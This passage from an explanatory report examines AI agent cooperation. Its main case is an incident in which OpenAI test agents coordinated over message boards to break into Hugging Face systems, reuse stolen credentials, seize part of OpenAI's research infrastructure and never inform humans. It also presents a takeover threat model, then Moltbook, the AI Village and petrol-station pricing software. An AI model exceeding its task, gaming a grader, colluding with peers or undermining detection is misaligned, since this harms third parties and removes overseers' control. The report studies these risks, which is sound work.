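| To learn about the grader or gain access to it | 97 |
| To find solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| To obtain credentials or shared infrastructure | 66 |
| To explore whatever turned up | 44 |
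| Another agent had assigned the work, or agents had divided it up | 25 |
| To reset the program they were supposed to break into | 25 |
| To help other agents or strengthen the group | 21 |

Nearly all of these agents were looking for something that might improve their own score, and only about a fifth mentioned helping others. METR did not have time to check the sorting in detail, so the smaller differences may mean little.

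Many agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. One refused to take part because it considered the activity malicious. Another kept using stolen access but avoided deleting or restarting Hugging Face's machines. More often, agents had doubts but did not change their behaviour. One acknowledged that the attack was out of scope and then wrote, "task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

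At least once, one agent restrained another. An agent was considering emailing the owner of a private dataset, using email access it had found on a hacked machine, and asked the group for consent. Another agent vetoed the email as social engineering (manipulating people to get access), and the first agent complied.

Messages from other agents could also lead an agent to set aside its concerns about an action. OpenAI describes an agent that paused because it thought an action against Hugging Face was unauthorised, and another agent that then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline. Venkatesh Rao reports in an AI-assisted essay that the first agent treated this message as authorisation and proceeded. An AI that defers to other AIs may therefore act as incautiously as the least cautious of them.

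### Why nobody told a human

METR searched all its transcripts for agents that considered telling a human about the cheating or the attack. It found between three and six, and none did. Some thought reporting was not their task. Others saw no easy way to reach a person and did not look for one. A few posted their concerns on the message board, which they treated as a reasonable authority.

This incident weakens the hope that a large conspiracy will always contain an informer. If each of 1,200 agents had an independent 1 per cent chance of telling a human, the chance of none doing so would be about six in a million. Either the chance was well below 1 per cent or the agents' choices were not independent, and both are plausible for copies of one model. But there is no sign that OpenAI had offered a reward for informing or given the agents an obvious way to do it, so the incident does not show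 whether AIs would inform on each other for a reward.

The agents did not end the attack themselves. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of them stopped running at once, including all eleven that METR identified as the attack's main coordinators. METR does not know the cause but thinks an outside process probably killed them. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. Some noticed they had lost access and decided to wait.

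Agents then returned to OpenAI's own systems and gained control of part of its research infrastructure. According to OpenAI's technical report, an alert on 19 July led the company to stop the tests. By 25 July it had stopped all training and use of the research model, which it could do because it controlled the machines the agents ran on. It had missed earlier chances to intervene. Staff had seen an agent using a message board in late May, and in June, responders who traced suspicious activity to an ExploitGym test advised that there was no need to stop it.

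### Alarmed and cautious readings

Ajeya Cotra, one of the three investigators, considers the incident a major warning and possibly the last clear one. Writing in a personal capacity, she said it felt more than halfway from the simple cheating AI models had been doing six months earlier to a full AI takeover.

Cotra thinks another jump of this size in the agents' scale, cooperation, ambition and deceptiveness could lead them to keep a hidden operation running inside an AI company. The operation could draw in newer models and weaken the systems meant to detect it. The agents could gain control of the company as it handed over more of its work, and by then governments and armies might depend on its AIs. She expects agents to be capable of the first step, setting up the hidden operation, by about February 2027.

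"More than halfway" is an impression, and the rest may be harder. To take over, agents would need goals that outlast their tasks and would have to hide from people. METR found only rare and weak reasoning about evading human notice. Cotra answers that these agents were not trying hard to be stealthy, and could easily have done more if they had wanted to fool people instead of a grader.

OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" that combined impossible tasks, very persistent models and messages that led agents away from their assigned goals. It had trained the research model to persist and to collaborate with other agents. It believes the agents' habit of improvising ways to contact each other grew out of this training and that rewards then reinforced it. On this account, the agents learned to work together partly through training, then did so in a setting where OpenAI had not intended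 it.

In later tests, OpenAI gave a model the instructions and software used in OpenAI's products. The model's tendency to break into systems outside its ExploitGym task fell by a factor of more than 100. Like the experiments in which clearer instructions improved teams, this suggests that people can change how agents behave without first changing the agents' values. However, a fall from 10 per cent to 0.1 per cent, for example, would still leave 1,000 cases among a million agents.

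Rao accepts that the agents made their own plans and, to some extent, organised themselves, but argues that nobody has shown that they invented an independent final goal. Learned teamwork, imitation of roles or general helpfulness could explain their cooperation without the special reasoning that some theorists expect among copies. Rao also cites the neuroscientist Anil Seth, who objects to attributing human feelings to the agents, and the security engineer Heidy Khlaaf, who argues that talk of "rogue" AI can obscure OpenAI's failure to isolate and monitor its agents. The newsletter Interconnects says that the leading AI companies are probably not watching their models closely enough.

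These explanations are only partly reassuring. AIs that cooperate with each other out of trained helpfulness could cause serious harm without plotting against people. But developers may be able to change a trained habit, and AIs that are helpful in general may also be willing to help people. The security failures matter too, because a stable arrangement would have to survive some careless companies.

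Albergotti (2026) writes in *Humans can't fight AI with AI* that the incident was a real-world test of countering rogue AIs with other AIs, and that the idea "came up short". The test was very limited, because the agents came from one company, had the same kind of task and were trying to get a better score. None of them had the job of protecting Hugging Face, and none stood to lose if the others succeeded. The incident is strong evidence against relying on copies of similar models to restrain each other, but it does not show what AIs with rival owners or conflicting goals would do. METR does note that other companies' agents have also improvised message boards, so OpenAI's models are not the only ones that make contact with each other.

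### What the records leave out

OpenAI selected the transcripts that METR studied, mostly by searching for agents that had used the main message board. Most of the agents OpenAI started are therefore missing from the sample. Even if OpenAI had started only 20,000 agents, the 1,200 on the message board would be 6 per cent of them. The others may have solved their tasks, run out of budget or never looked for help. The figure of more than 90 per cent joining the attack describes agents that were already breaking the rules together.

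OpenAI also set the dates that METR could examine, which left out most of the later attack on its own systems. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, though METR says nothing important to its conclusions is missing except where the report notes it. METR adds that it did not want to discourage companies from inviting investigators in future, and that this affected some of its drafting and editing decisions.

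Three people could not read transcripts that often ran to millions of words or word fragments, so they gave most of the analysis to copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack. These copies made mistakes and often adopted the point of view of the agents they were studying, and METR could not rule out that the copies had lied. The counts of agents and messages are probably more reliable than the accounts of motives, especially since an agent's written reasoning may not reveal what caused its behaviour.

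### Public networks and long-running projects

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, opened in January 2026 and soon had 1.5 million registered agents. They posted about consciousness, founded a lobster-themed religion and seemed to discuss talking where humans could not read their messages. At first, this looked like a much larger case of AIs organising themselves.

The security company Wiz found that only about 17,000 people owned Moltbook's 1.5 million agents, and that the site had no way of checking whether a poster was an AI. Harlan Stewart, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, investigated three of the most widely shared screenshots about private communication. Two led back to people marketing messaging apps for AIs, and the third showed a post that did not exist. The posts that made Moltbook famous are therefore poor evidence of how its agents behaved without human direction.

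Most of the activity on Moltbook was much duller. David Holtz analysed the network's first three and a half days and found that more than 93 per cent of comments received no reply. About a third of the messages were exact copies of others. Many agents in one place do not necessarily form a group that can act together. The agents in OpenAI's test were more capable and shared a problem they could work on better together, whereas most agents on Moltbook needed nothing from each other.

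The AI Village is a smaller project that the non-profit Sage has run in public since April 2025. A few agents, built on models from competing companies, each have a computer and share a group chat. People usually set them a common goal. The first four agents raised about $2,000 for charity, and a later group organised an event in a San Francisco park that 23 people attended.

The agents have also annoyed people while pursuing harmless goals. In 2025, some of them sent charities and games journalists about 300 emails, most of which contained errors or false claims. That December, when their goal was to perform acts of kindness, they sent unwanted thank-you messages to well-known programmers. After one recipient complained angrily, the organisers told the agents to stop sending unsolicited emails.

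The AI Village is perhaps the closest existing thing to a few different AIs operating alongside people for a long time, and so far it has been peaceful. But the agents control almost nothing, and people choose their goals and can switch them off. Viewers could talk to the early agents, so some of what those agents did was a response to humans. Peace under these conditions is weak evidence of how AIs would behave if they had something to gain from conflict.

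### Petrol stations that use pricing software

The best long-term evidence from a real market concerns much simpler programs. Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. Stephanie Assad and colleagues studied how it affected stations' margins, the difference between what they charge for fuel and what they pay for it.

Stations without a nearby competitor did not earn higher margins after adopting the software. In markets with two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted it. When both adopted it, margins rose by 28 per cent, according to the 2020 version of the study. A station that had been making 8 cents a litre would make just over 10. The increase began about a year after both had adopted the software, which suggests that the programs gradually learned not to undercut each other.

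These results resemble those of the laboratory pricing experiments, but here real customers paid the higher prices. The study's 2024 published version found a similar pattern in markets with three stations, where margins rose only if all three used the software. One station setting prices without it seems to have been enough to prevent the increase. This gives some support to the hope that a single independent AI could disrupt an arrangement that harms people.

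Assad and colleagues could not see which stations used the software. They inferred it from sudden changes in pricing behaviour, such as how often a station changed its prices, so they must have misclassified some stations. Stations that adopt software may also differ in other ways from those that don't. They tried to correct for this by using adoption across a station's brand to predict whether that station would adopt. They could not observe how the programs kept margins high, or whether the owners understood what was happening. The owners gained from the high margins either way, so they had little reason to intervene on their customers' behalf.
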